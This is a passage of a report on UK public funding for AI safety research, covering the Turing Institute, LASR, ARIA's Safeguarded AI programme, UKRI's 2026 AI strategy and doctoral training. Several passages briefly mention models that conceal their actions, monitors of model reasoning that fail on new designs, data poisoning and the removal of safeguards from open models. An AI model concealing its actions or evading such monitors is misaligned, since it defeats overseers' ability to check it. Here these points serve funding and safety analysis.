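The Turing's security researchers were in the strongest position. Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell had won one of the AI Security Institute's first grants, to study how disinformation made with AI could lead to public disorder during a security incident, a topic close to the work Williamson later made a priority. Turing researchers also took part in the data poisoning study on Isambard-AI, which would fit the new focus well.

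Ethics and fairness researchers were more exposed. A project on whether hospital software treats ethnic groups alike might survive because it helps the NHS adopt AI, or because a medical charity pays for it. A general study of fairness would have neither advantage. Outside funding for such work could also be short-term. The Turing's BRAID project on the ethics of digital twins (computer models of real objects or systems) had lasted six months.

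Alignment researchers probably lost least, since the £100 million was never meant for their subject.

The five-year award was always the Turing's, but its 13 partner universities lost some of their say over how to use it. An academic who wanted partners for a project on pollution, for example, now needed a link to a government mission or an outside funder. The April 2026 review recommended "reinstating" external scientific advice and scrutiny, which suggests that academics had also lost a formal way to influence the Turing's research.

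In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked how the government would stop a new cyber-defence programme from affecting funding for the Turing's other research. In an answer republished by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd described Kyle's proposals and said they would build on the Turing's existing strengths.

### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

Some universities had already begun to benefit from security money. In November 2024, eight months before Kyle's letter, Pat McFadden, a senior Cabinet Office minister, launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) at a NATO conference. McFadden spoke of staying ahead in a "new AI arms race". According to LASR (2024), the laboratory's funding came from the Integrated Security Fund, a government budget for national security work.

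The first round was worth £8.22 million. Sims, writing in *Security Matters*, described a "catalytic" model in which the government pays first and invites companies to add money later. Plexal, a company that runs innovation programmes, listed the other partners:

- Universities: Oxford and Queen's University Belfast.
- The Turing.
- Government departments: the Foreign Office and DSIT.
- Security and research bodies: GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and what was then the AI Safety Institute.

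LASR studies security risks to AI, such as a criminal corrupting the data used to train a bank's fraud detector, and risks from AI, such as a criminal using a chatbot to find flaws in the bank's website. Oxford's researchers are examining weak points in the supply chains behind AI systems and how well prepared countries are for attacks, according to the University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research*. The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2024) is also taking part. Belfast contributes its Centre for Secure Information Technologies, a national centre for cyber security (LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*).

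The hypothetical Cambridge group would find it hard to get this money. Cambridge is not a named partner, and LASR works with other universities "as appropriate", which is less useful to an applicant than an open call with a deadline. The sums are also modest. If Oxford, Belfast and the Turing had split the whole £8.22 million equally, each would have received about £2.7 million, less than the funding for one of RAi UK's keystone projects.

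### What the law says about ARIA

Parliament gave ARIA much stronger protection than the Turing has. The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* lets a minister direct ARIA if this is "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security", but gives ministers no general power to do so. Ministers cannot abolish ARIA before February 2032, and would then need the approval of both Houses.

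Other promises go further than the Act. DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) says that "ARIA, not ministers" will decide which programmes to run. The UK government used almost the same words in its original policy for the agency. In the *ARIA independence agreement*, which the business department (BEIS) drew up before DSIT existed, the UK's governments promised not to direct ARIA's funding "through legislation or other means". The framework agreement does not create legal powers, though, so ARIA might not be able to enforce it against a minister.

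| | The Turing | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Charity with universities and EPSRC as members | Public body created by an Act |
| Core public money | About £20 million a year through EPSRC | £184 million in 2025/26 from its department |
| Who chooses the research | Its executives and trustees | Programme directors, with ARIA's executives |
| Ministers' power to give orders | None of their own | National security only |
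| Ministers' other influence | Future funding | Size and conditions of grants; choice of chair |

The national security exception covers more than it appears to. Kyle cited national security to justify his demands on the Turing, and a minister could order ARIA to meet similar demands on the same grounds. No minister appears to have done so.

ARIA is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. It has agreed to publish the names of those who receive its programme funding, except where national security prevents this. Outsiders can therefore usually find out who received money, but they are less likely to find out why others did not.

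### Safeguarded AI: proof as well as testing

ARIA's main AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI, began in mid-2024 under David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer. Its budget is £59 million (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*). Its original aim was to give AI the kind of numerical safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft (Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI*).

Most AI safety researchers test a system many times and look for failures. That can miss a failure that occurs once in a million cases. Dalrymple wanted a mathematical proof that covers every case at once. For software that helps to run an electricity grid, the method would work roughly as follows:

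1. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid, including how uncertain they are about demand, weather and faults.
2. They specify what counts as safe, for example a chance of blackout below 0.1%.
3. An AI system designs the control software and produces a "certificate", a mathematical argument that the software meets the specification.
4. A small program that people have good reason to trust checks the certificate. If the check fails, nobody uses the software.
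5. Once the software is running, a monitor compares the real grid with the model, and a simpler backup takes over if they stop matching.

Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham leads an ARIA project on a kind of certificate that mathematicians call a supermartingale. It gives every possible state of the grid a score of zero or more. Every blackout scores at least 1, and the software must never cause the score to rise on average. If the grid starts at 0.001, its average score can never exceed 0.001, so the chance that it ever reaches a blackout is at most 0.1%. An AI system may need a long search to find a suitable scoring rule, but checking one is much easier.

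Even an AI system that wanted to cause a blackout would have to produce a valid proof that its software was safe, so the method does not require the system to have good intentions. But it depends on the first two steps, because the proof will not cover a type of storm that the engineers left out of their model. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann acknowledges that people would need to check the specifications and assumptions with particular care. The method is also harder to apply to chatbots, as is the earlier research on verifiability in the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme.

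### The university teams

Universities lead most of the 22 theory teams that ARIA lists. UK universities lead 13, including three at Oxford and two at UCL, and universities in Italy and Estonia lead three more. ARIA marks seven of the 22 as closed, including four led by UK universities, but they may just have finished on time.

Many of these researchers work on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, or on the logic of programming languages. Few would have had an obvious route to funding from RAi UK or the Taskforce. ARIA therefore brought new people into AI safety research, though a group that wanted to study how today's chatbots behave would not have fitted in easily.

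ARIA also funded six teams from economics, law, philosophy and related subjects to study who should decide what counts as safe. Nine more teams worked on applications, two of them led by Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Another, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply business to find uses for the method.

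### ARIA changes its mind

ARIA never made the largest single award, which was worth £18 million, or 31% of the programme's budget. Its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered the money to one organisation that would develop AI systems able to do the modelling and proofs. Universities could not host it directly, according to fundsforNGOs, so an academic team would have had to help set up or join a separate non-profit. ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to prepare full proposals.

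ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed on 1 October 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Dalrymple told colleagues the competition would probably end without a winner, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping it at once. The chief executive agreed in a single call. ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's mathematical tools.

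The second change came in early 2026, when ARIA dropped a planned round of funding for uses such as energy networks and turned to cyber security, partly because powerful AI with dangerous uses had become openly available. Existing application projects could run to their planned end, and ARIA considered extending a few. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director. In the new plan, Ammann also wrote that countries had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should be used only behind a mathematical "gatekeeper". The programme would instead try to make society more resilient.

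By December 2026, ARIA was accepting proposals to build critical software with machine-checked proofs of its security. It had moved this programme from its "Mathematics for Safe AI" area of work to "Trust Everything, Everywhere". Teams would work in eight-week sprints while a separate group tried to break what they built. Academics can apply, but the format suits engineers better than PhD students, who need several years on one problem. ARIA also expected to fund few projects this way.

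These were reasonable decisions about the research. Paying £18 million for abilities that companies were about to provide would have been a poor use of public money, and secure software protects people from misuse of AI. But the teams that had spent months on proposals ended up in much the same position as if a minister had intervened.

### A larger budget, but for what?

ARIA's yearly allocation is due to rise from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30, according to the research budgets that DSIT published in October 2025. That would double its budget in real terms, assuming inflation of 2% a year, but none of the increase is reserved for AI safety.

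ARIA's directors can propose programmes in any science. Its first group had seven programmes, including one on synthetic plants, and by 2025 it was funding nearly 200 teams. Safeguarded AI costs about £17 million a year on average, or 9% of ARIA's 2025/26 allocation. A programme of the same size would take 4% of the 2029/30 allocation.

Safeguarded AI is due to finish at the end of 2027, more than a year before the £400 million arrives. Ammann has asked whether another funding call in 2027 would be worthwhile, but ARIA has not promised a successor. ARIA could choose to spend far more on AI safety. Because it is independent, ministers could not easily make it do so and have little power to stop it.

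### What independence protected

ARIA's legal position protected its choice of subject. Its Safeguarded AI programme kept its £59 million under Sunak, Starmer and Burnham, while the Turing changed direction a year after Labour took office. The Turing was also legally independent, but it had no guaranteed income, and many of its staff had lost confidence in its chief executive and chair. Stronger leaders might have negotiated a smaller change, but they probably could not have refused to change at all.

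Neither arrangement kept university researchers on their original topics. Both bodies now put more effort into security, the Turing under pressure from a minister and ARIA because its managers thought the technology had changed. ARIA honoured its existing projects, which left mathematicians with signed contracts fairly safe but exposed those who had planned their careers around the next funding round.

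Ministers can still influence ARIA through its funding and its board. They cannot close it before 2032, but the Act does not say how much funding they must give it. They also appoint its chair, who appoints its chief executive. Salmon (2026) reported in *The briefing* in September that ARIA was losing its chair, which gave Burnham's government an early chance to influence the agency without changing the law.

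## What does UKRI's 2026 AI strategy offer safety researchers?

UKRI published its first AI strategy on 19 February 2026, with about £1.6 billion to spend over four years. Safety research falls mainly under one of its six priorities, responsible and trustworthy AI, which has no published budget. The strategy's first large investment was in two laboratories, led by UCL and Oxford, chosen through a competition where safety was a small part of the assessment. A later, much smaller funding call on explainable AI suits safety researchers better.

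### Six priorities without separate budgets

The table shows what each priority in the strategy could offer a safety researcher.

| Priority | Most relevant part |
|---|---|
| Technology development | Explainable AI, AI agents and systems that keep a person involved in decisions |
| AI in research | Shared test facilities and tools for scientists |
| Skills and talent | More doctoral and fellowship places |
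| Innovation and adoption | "Assured" AI for infrastructure, intelligence and cyber defence |
| Responsible and trustworthy AI | Research on assurance, safety, explainability and bias |
| Data and infrastructure | Expansion of the AIRR |

Charlotte Deane, who heads both EPSRC and UKRI's AI programme, writes in the foreword that UKRI must understand alignment and malicious use, but alignment is not named as a subject in any of the strategy's six priorities. Under responsible AI, UKRI wants tested systems in regulated sectors by 2031, with "demonstrable safety, fairness and accountability". This goal fits hospital diagnostic software better than experimental AI agents. Among UKRI's safety objectives, Computer Weekly listed joint leadership on standards for "safer, greener AI", an objective that combines safety with carbon emissions.

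The strategy brought no new money. UKRI had published the AI total two months earlier in its four-year budget, and that total includes work for DSIT that could still change. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* gives figures for only two items, up to £137 million for AI in scientific discovery and £36 million for Cambridge's supercomputer, and ministers had already announced both.

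UKRI's delivery plan for 2026/27 gives no sum for responsible AI either. The planned work is training for small companies through the arts and humanities programme BRAID, plus studies and international partnerships on standards.

### More or less than before?

Without a budget for the priority, the only possible comparison is with the cost of matching the 2023 and 2024 programmes. RAi UK's £35 million comes to almost £9 million a year over its original four years. King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* instead gives £31 million over five years, or about £6 million a year. BRAID adds about £2.5 million a year, so RAi UK and BRAID together cost roughly £10 million a year.

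If RAi UK's keystone projects and BRAID's demonstrators spend their funding evenly over time, about £7.5 million of that older money will be spent during the new strategy, after April 2026. To finish those projects and also start new ones at the earlier rate, UKRI would need about £50 million over four years, or 3% of the AI total. Splitting the total equally between the six priorities would give each £264 million, but UKRI has not promised to do this.

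UKRI could therefore easily exceed the earlier rate, though its plans for 2026/27 suggest a slow start. Whether it does also depends on what counts as responsible AI. The explainable AI call is worth about £5 million a year, half the earlier rate, but it is at least as much technology development as responsible AI.

### The three-part budget

The strategy follows a change in how UKRI divides its money. Since April 2026, UKRI has had three main budgets: £14.5 billion for curiosity-driven research, £8.3 billion for government priorities and £7.4 billion for innovative companies. A further £8.4 billion pays for shared support such as training and infrastructure.

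Research groups cannot apply for most of the curiosity-driven funding. Universities in England receive £8.9 billion of it by formula, and only £3.3 billion is open to applications on topics that researchers choose. The table compares EPSRC's share of that £3.3 billion with the two AI budgets, based on UKRI's figures.

| £ million | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
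| EPSRC open applications, all subjects | 292 | 294 | 288 | 295 | 1,170 |
| AI, under government priorities | 143 | 254 | 340 | 397 | 1,133 |
| AI, under support for companies | 101 | 109 | 115 | 127 | 452 |

In 2026/27, EPSRC has twice as much for open applications as UKRI has for AI under government priorities. In 2028/29, the AI budget is larger than EPSRC's open funding, even though the open funding also has to cover chemistry, engineering, mathematics and physics. If prices rise by 2% a year, EPSRC's open funding will buy about 5% less in 2029/30 than in 2026/27.

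Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* describes the same pattern across UKRI, with flat funding for curiosity-driven research and a large increase for government priorities. UKRI replies that universities will receive more overall, because they can also compete for the priority money. A safety group can compete for that money only if the calls cover its subject.

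### One safety proposal under each heading

Suppose the Cambridge group wants £480,000 to look inside a model for signs that it is concealing its actions.

**Curiosity-driven research.** The group can apply to EPSRC at any time and describe the project as safety research. Reviewers judge proposals on quality, regardless of subject. UKRI has promised guidance by January 2027 that would let assessors give more weight to novelty, which might help. But the project has to compete with proposals from every other subject EPSRC funds.

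For funding under **government priorities**, the group has to wait for a suitable call. One opened in August 2026, when UKRI offered up to £10 million for research on explainable AI, enough for about 20 projects of the maximum size. The Cambridge project fits two of the call's example topics, mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour) and research on the written steps a model takes to reach an answer.

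The group would then have to:

1. Show that the idea is speculative and explain why an ordinary EPSRC grant would not suit it.
2. Explain how success would serve the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Industrial Strategy.
3. Review about eight rival proposals, or lose its own chance of a grant.
4. Accept a ranking based on rivals' reviews, with no panel and no right of reply.

The grant could pay for postdoctoral researchers but not PhD students, and it would last two years at most. UKRI also refused to fund projects that were mostly legal, ethical or social research, so a team studying who is responsible for a deceptive agent would need other funding. UKRI justified the call partly by saying that concerns about safety and bias had become barriers to adoption. Clifford had made the same argument in the action plan, but UKRI used it to support research that alignment specialists want to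 do.

**Support for companies.** UKRI plans to help young AI businesses get products ready for market. To use this support, the group would need to form a company or find one that wanted to sell the group's monitor. A working monitor might qualify, but the original experiment probably would not, because a company can't sell the finding that a model hides things.

UKRI also wants its spending on government priorities to attract private money. Its target is an average of £3 in outside investment for every £1 it spends across these two budgets. The target applies to the whole portfolio, so a single project can miss it, but it still gives officials a reason to prefer subjects that attract investors.

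### What the laboratory competition asked for

In March 2026, EPSRC offered up to £40 million over six years for one university-led laboratory, in its largest AI competition of the year. The call, UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, was for new approaches to AI that commercial laboratories were not pursuing because the work was too early or too risky. Safety was not its subject, but the call set no further research priorities, so a consortium could have proposed a laboratory for designing AI systems that are safe from the start.

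The call's five aims did not encourage safety research. They were to secure a UK stake in future AI, strengthen the supply of talent, bring leading researchers together, increase research capacity and attract investment, including from frontier AI companies.

Ministers put more emphasis on reliability. The UK government's announcement, *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*, said the research could tackle "hallucinations, short memory and unpredictability". Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that if Britain made the breakthroughs, it could make sure "our values are baked in from the outset".

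The timetable favoured large, established teams. Applications closed on 31 March, less than four weeks after ministers announced the competition. UKRI normally expects calls to stay open for at least eight weeks, according to its *Future research and innovation funding opportunities*. Applicants also needed a record of world-leading work in fundamental AI. A small safety group could realistically take part only if a larger one invited it.

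### How EPSRC judged the proposals

Raia Hadsell, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind who advises the government as an AI ambassador, chaired the expert panel that interviewed the applicants in April. She was well placed to say what commercial laboratories were already doing, which mattered because the competition was meant to avoid duplicating their work.

The panel used eight criteria in three grades:

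- Primary: the vision and approach; the team's ability.
- Secondary major: the university's support; the training environment.
- Secondary: work with partners; costs; doctoral students; ethics and responsible research.

Safety came under the last of these. Applicants had up to 500 words to explain the ethical issues and how they would limit harm, including misuse and accidents, compared with 2,000 words to describe their team. They could also explain why they thought their work raised no ethical issues.

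According to UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment Form* (2026), EPSRC would first assess applicants' vision and leadership, then examine partnerships and responsible research "in more depth" at a review after it had chosen a winner. It wanted a simpler application because the laboratory had to start on 1 May. This was fair to applicants, who had four weeks to write a proposal, but it meant that a weak safety plan was unlikely to stop anyone from winning the award.

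From the beginning, EPSRC required every laboratory to pay for at least one member of staff responsible for equality, diversity and inclusion. A similar requirement for a safety lead would have cost little and given one person the job of raising problems.

Reliability was one of the ministers' aims, and safety was part of a minor criterion. EPSRC included neither in the aims it set for the laboratory.

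### Two laboratories for £60 million

On 23 June the government announced two winners instead of one, sharing up to £60 million. Ministers said this went "further than first planned". The total did increase, but the average for each laboratory fell from £40 million to £30 million.

UKRI initially gave each laboratory about £8 million, including £2 million for at least ten doctoral students. The remaining funding, about £44 million, depends on a later review, which UKRI scheduled for autumn 2026. The original timetable set the decision for the start of February 2027.

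The plan for a single laboratory also included 2 million GPU hours a year on the AIRR, 20 times what the Cambridge group needs for its whole experiment. The UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* promised the two laboratories computing power "worth tens of millions of pounds".

David Barber of UCL, who also directs the 2024 hub on generative models, leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh as partners. Its researchers want to design open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, possibly including home computers. Barber said that many current systems still gave inaccurate answers, partly because their designs were similar, and that a wider range of sciences could produce better ones.

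Jakob Foerster leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) at Oxford, with UCL and Imperial College London. The team will work on new ways for AI to learn without vast central computing, AI that works alongside people, and robots. The University of Oxford reported that the lab was recruiting partners and fellows, so safety researchers may still be able to join.

Both programmes could help safety research. The Cambridge group needs models it can download and inspect internally, and SOFAIR plans to build them. If these models run on ordinary hardware, the group will also depend less on the AIRR.

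The same features make misuse harder to prevent. Once a model is on thousands of home computers, its developer can't withdraw it or stop people from removing its safeguards. Existing safety methods may also fail on new designs, since many were developed for today's models. For example, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is no use for a model that doesn't write any. Someone in each laboratory would need to study these problems while the designs can still change, but the call did not require this.

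### AI adoption in science

In September 2026 UKRI opened a £5 million call for projects that apply AI to problems in priority areas of science and engineering. Each project could cost up to £250,000, of which UKRI would pay 80%. Projects could last up to a year from April 2027, and applications closed on 1 December.

UKRI described the purpose as unlocking "new opportunities" to apply AI, and did not mention safety in that description. Like the laboratory call, it probably asked applicants about ethics, since UKRI usually does. But a safety researcher would need to work on a scientist's problem. For instance, a chemist who uses an AI agent to plan experiments needs to know whether the agent has invented a result or skipped a check. The Cambridge group could help with that as a partner in a project whose main goal was better chemistry.

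### Does safety belong inside general AI research?

The laboratories' leaders treat making AI better and making it safer as largely the same project. Foerster promised systems that would be "more efficient, more open and better aligned with human needs". Kedar Pandya of EPSRC expected fundamental research to "strengthen trust and reliability". A good argument for this approach is that a system's designers can remove a weakness that outsiders could only detect. A safety researcher inside a £30 million laboratory also has colleagues and computing power that a £480,000 grant can't buy.

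No safety researcher appears to have publicly criticised the strategy or the laboratories for folding safety into broader AI research. The case for separate safety funding rests on earlier experience, when the Institute's Alignment Project had more promising applicants than it could fund and general AI funding had not filled the gap.

The two sides also mean different things by "reliable". Barber's example was a model that gives wrong answers, which users notice and companies already want to fix. An agent that hides its actions might answer every question correctly, so a laboratory could meet its targets for accuracy and cost without learning anything about deception.

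EPSRC can still influence this through the review that will decide on the remaining £44 million. It has said it will examine responsible research more closely, and it could ask each laboratory who will test its new designs for dangerous behaviour and what share of the budget will fund that testing.

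## Which doctoral centres, scholarships and fellowships train AI safety researchers?

UKRI's doctoral centres probably provide about 23 publicly funded PhD places a year with a safety or responsible AI theme. The number could be between 8 and 34, depending on what counts as safety and how many students industry pays for. York, Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt lead the three centres that offer these places, and all three bid for funding before ministers announced the Taskforce. Most of the scholarships and fellowships that ministers added later are for people who want to use AI in another subject or work in the technology industry.

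### How a doctoral centre works

One or more universities propose a centre on a set theme. If UKRI funds it, the centre typically recruits about 12 students a year for five years and pays each student's fees and living costs for four years. A centre that opens in 2024 therefore takes its last students in 2028, and they finish in 2032.

Each year's students train together before they specialise. At the UKRI AI CDT in Decision Making for Complex Systems, which Manchester and Cambridge run jointly, students spend the first year on courses and the next three on research. At York, applicants work out the details of their projects with a supervisor after they are offered a place (University of York's *SAINTS CDT*). King's College London and Imperial College London's joint centre also gives students a group project with companies, a hackathon and the chance of an internship (STAI CDT's *PhD programme*).

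Outside partners pay part of the cost of doctoral centres. UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence* lists £100 million from UKRI, £78 million from partners and £23 million from universities for the AI centres that opened in 2019. UKRI expected these centres to train about 1,000 students, which works out at about £200,000 per student from all three sources. Partners also provide data, placements and sometimes jobs. The air traffic company NATS supports York's centre because it expects to use AI in its safety-critical systems (University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS*).

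A centre's theme is hard to change once students have accepted places because of it, partners have signed up to it and UKRI has promised the money. York's centre won its funding under Sunak, took its first students under Starmer and has continued under Burnham. A minister who disliked its subject could refuse to fund a successor, but the existing students would still need to finish their theses.

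### Safe and Trusted AI, 2019

UKRI funded 16 centres in its 2019 round, mostly on healthcare, the environment and AI methods. Two had a safety or responsible AI theme in their names: Safe and Trusted AI, at King's and Imperial, and Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI, at Bath.

The doctoral centre at King's College London planned to take about 65 students in five intakes from September 2019, or about 13 per intake (*King's to share in £100 million investment in AI*, 2019). It seems to have kept close to that rate, since Albert Meroño Peñuela of King's advertised 12 funded places for September 2022.

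The centre specialises in symbolic AI, in which people write down a system's knowledge and rules. A warehouse robot might have a rule never to enter an aisle while someone is working there, and a program can check every route it plans against that rule. Large language models have no such written rules to check. King's and Imperial chose this focus about four years before ChatGPT appeared, and their fifth intake arrived ten months after its release.

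The theme left students some room to adapt. Katharine Sparks is combining language models with software that reasons over databases of linked facts, to make up for the models' inconsistency (STAI CDT's *Nathalie Kirch*). Lennart Wachowiak has worked on robots that explain their actions to users (STAI CDT's *Student News*). The centre's website also lists a student from PHAWM, the AI auditing project that Responsible AI UK funds, so the centre has attracted a little money from outside its original grant.

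King's and Imperial sought funding for a successor called Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI, which would have taught students to combine symbolic methods with methods that learn from data. UKRI shortlisted the bid in 2023 but did not fund it. King's now runs its own doctoral programme under the same name, with researchers in computing, law and digital humanities (King's College London's *STaR-AI*). It supports work on certifying that AI systems are safe and on how AI affects workers.

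### The centres announced before Bletchley

On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit, UKRI named 12 new AI centres at 16 universities. It was providing £117 million, and partners had promised another £110 million in cash, equipment and expertise.

The competition began well before the summit, although the timing suggested a link between them. C2D3 gave 23 February 2023 as the closing date for outline bids. UKRI's panels drew up the shortlist on 25 and 26 April, just after ministers announced the Taskforce's £100 million. By the time UKRI chose the winners, after July, Sunak had turned his attention to AI safety, but UKRI could only choose from the bids it already had.

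UKRI (2023) lists 32 shortlisted bids, six of which have "safe", "safety", "trustworthy", "responsible" or "dependable" in their titles. UKRI funded three of those six and nine of the other 26. Bids with these words in their titles did slightly better, but the numbers are too small to show that UKRI favoured them.

**York**'s centre, SAINTS, has the strongest focus on safety. It plans to train 60 students to keep AI systems safe once they are in use. If a cancer screening service retrained its software on new patients, a York student could study how to check that the update had not made it worse for one ethnic group. The University of York's *Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI* (2023) called SAINTS the UK's only multidisciplinary PhD programme focused solely on AI safety. The programme accepts lawyers, philosophers and sociologists as well as computer scientists.

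SAINTS also covers some of the same problems as alignment research. One of its two themes includes effective human oversight of increasingly autonomous systems, and its suggested reading includes *Concrete problems in AI safety*, an influential 2016 paper on how AI systems can do harm while pursuing the goals they were given. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, later joined the Taskforce's advisory board. A student who wanted to study agents that conceal their actions would have a reasonable case for a place, although many of York's partners are more interested in transport and healthcare.

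Edinburgh's doctoral centre planned to train more than 50 students in responsible and trustworthy language technology, such as chatbots and voice assistants. The students study the technology's technical, social, design and legal problems, including biased data and products that take decisions away from people. The centre's partners include Google, Meta, Microsoft and the BBC.

**Heriot-Watt's** centre, run with Edinburgh, trains students to build dependable robots for homes and workplaces. Both directors had led parts of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. Their bid gave equal weight to its main priority area, responsible and trustworthy AI, and its main cross-cutting theme, business productivity.

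The government said students at all 12 centres would learn about "responsible, trustworthy, and safe AI". This training could give a future designer of medical software useful habits, but a course prepares students for safety research much less than a thesis on the subject does.

The government presented the centres as part of a "£118 million boost" to skills, £117 million of which it had already announced (UK government's *Britain to be made AI match-fit with £118 million skills package*). The remaining £1 million matches the cost of a scheme to help AI researchers move to the UK.

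### How many places a year?

The table shows the estimated number of publicly funded places in each yearly intake at the three centres. UKRI's shortlist gives no student numbers for Heriot-Watt, so its intake is assumed to be the same as York's.

| Lead university | All places per year | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| York | 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Edinburgh | 10 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Heriot-Watt | 12 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
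| Total | 34 | 8 | 23 | 34 |

The low estimate includes only York's centre, because the other two are closer to responsible AI than to safety. It also assumes public money pays for two-thirds of the places, the share at Lincoln's centre for AI in farming, where UKRI funds 40 of 60 students and industry and the universities fund the rest. The best estimate applies the same share to all three centres. The high estimate assumes public money pays for every place.

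If Bath's centre was average-sized, the same method gives about 17 places a year for the 2019 round (range 9 to 25). The 2023 round therefore probably added about six places a year.

The number of students working on AI safety is probably higher than this estimate, which leaves out King's own programme, students whose universities support them from general doctoral funding, and safety projects at centres with other themes, such as Oxford's centre for autonomous machines. The Cambridge group could try the centre that Manchester and Cambridge share, which admits students project by project. None of the three centres in the table has alignment as its named theme.

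### Extra money for home students

In December 2025 the government introduced TechExpert, which adds up to £10,000 a year to the stipends (living allowances) of some PhD students. It began with 500 students, and by July 2026 the government had raised this to 1,000 over two yearly intakes (UK government, *TechExpert*, 2026).

The government chose centres that matched the technologies in its Industrial Strategy, including quantum computing, semiconductors and engineering biology. The July list of 39 programmes includes York's and Edinburgh's centres but not Heriot-Watt's. Even if eligible students filled all 22 places that the York and Edinburgh centres together offer each year, they would make up only about 4% of each intake of 500.

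TechExpert shows how ministers can influence doctoral training without changing a centre's theme. They can make some centres more attractive than others, and the centres may then describe their work in the government's terms. In its advert for 2026 places, *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, the University of York invited applicants to help build national capability in AI safety as "part of the UK's modern industrial strategy", although the research it described had hardly changed since 2023.

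International students cannot get the extra money. The University of Edinburgh's *TechExpert* (2025) told applicants to a centre for AI in defence and security that the aim was to grow national capability. It acknowledged that this was difficult for international students, who already faced higher costs. At York, an international student can do the same research as a home student but receive about £9,000 a year less. York also has a limited number of funded places for international students.

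### Spärck scholarships

Kyle announced the Spärck AI scholarships in June 2025, following a recommendation in the AI Opportunities Action Plan. They would pay the fees and living costs of at least 100 master's students, from the UK and abroad, at nine universities: Bristol, Cambridge, Edinburgh, Imperial, Manchester, Newcastle, Oxford, Southampton and UCL. The first students were due to start in October 2026, according to the UK government's *Top talent backed with master's funding*.

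The government provided £17.2 million, and the universities agreed to add their own money. Split among 100 students, the government's share would be £172,000 each, close to the full cost of a PhD place in the 2019 centres. A master's degree usually takes a year, so the money probably covers several intakes or much more than fees and living costs.

Scholars may get a work placement at the Institute, which is the scheme's clearest link to safety. Other possible hosts include Darktrace, a cyber security company, and Faculty, which did safety research for the government before the Bletchley summit. The announcement did not give the number of placements at the Institute. A few months there could help a student decide to do a PhD on AI safety, but the scholarship would not pay for it. Kyle justified the scheme by pointing to economic growth and highly skilled jobs.

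### The 20 Turing AI Fellows

On 16 November 2026 UKRI announced 20 Turing AI Fellows, with more than £39 million of government funding. Seventeen hold Pioneer fellowships, which are for established researchers from other subjects who want to use AI. The other three hold Global fellowships, which bring AI researchers to the UK from abroad.

Suppose a fellow counts as a safety researcher if the project's main aim is to study or reduce harm from AI systems. Six of the projects UKRI described are on:

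- neutrino detectors for monitoring nuclear reactors
- conditions underground and beneath the seabed
- more than a million handwritten wills
- the search for dark matter
- protein design
- large-scale health data

None of the six meets the rule. Jocelyn Monroe of Oxford comes closest, because she plans to use the dark matter search to develop "more trustworthy AI systems" that can spot extremely rare events. Her project would count under a looser rule that included responsible and trustworthy AI. UKRI's announcement also promised improvements in "nuclear safety", meaning reactor safety.

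Six projects are too few to estimate how many of all 20 concern AI safety, but the entry rules make a high number unlikely. UKRI's *Turing AI pioneer interdisciplinary fellowships* restricts the Pioneer scheme to people without a background in core AI research, which excludes most established alignment researchers because they usually come from machine learning. A philosopher or lawyer could apply, but would need to use AI to solve a problem in their own field.

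The final awards also favoured people who use AI over people who study it. UKRI first planned up to 12 Pioneer awards, according to the University of Bath's *Demand management in place for Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships*, and made 17. EPSRC had offered up to five Global fellowships worth £4.5 million each (C2D3's *Restricted call*) and awarded three. If those three received the full amount, they took about £13.5 million, leaving about £1.5 million for each Pioneer award.

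Earlier Turing fellowships were for leading AI researchers. The government named five fellows in 2021, two in 2023 and three in 2024, partly to keep top researchers from leaving the UK (UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*).

### The new laboratories and the Institute

The new laboratories at UCL and Oxford each have £2 million for at least ten doctoral students, or up to £200,000 per student. The UK government reserved none of these places for safety research. If a quarter of 20 students chose a safety topic, there would be five new safety students, or fewer than two a year if the laboratories recruited over three years.

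The Institute helps train researchers through its grants and jobs. One of its systemic safety grants funded a university postdoctoral post for Richard Willis, a student from the King's and Imperial centre. In a job advert, the Institute welcomed applicants with a range of experience and said they would work with people who had come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An older advert that appears to be the Institute's, copied on taffin.tech, offered junior roles with mentoring from senior staff. A young researcher might learn more about frontier models in such a job than in many university departments, but would not earn a doctorate.

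It would also be hard to combine a job at the Institute with a place at SAINTS, because York does not accept part-time students who have full-time jobs. Someone at the Institute would have to reduce their hours or leave before joining.

### From trusted AI to growth

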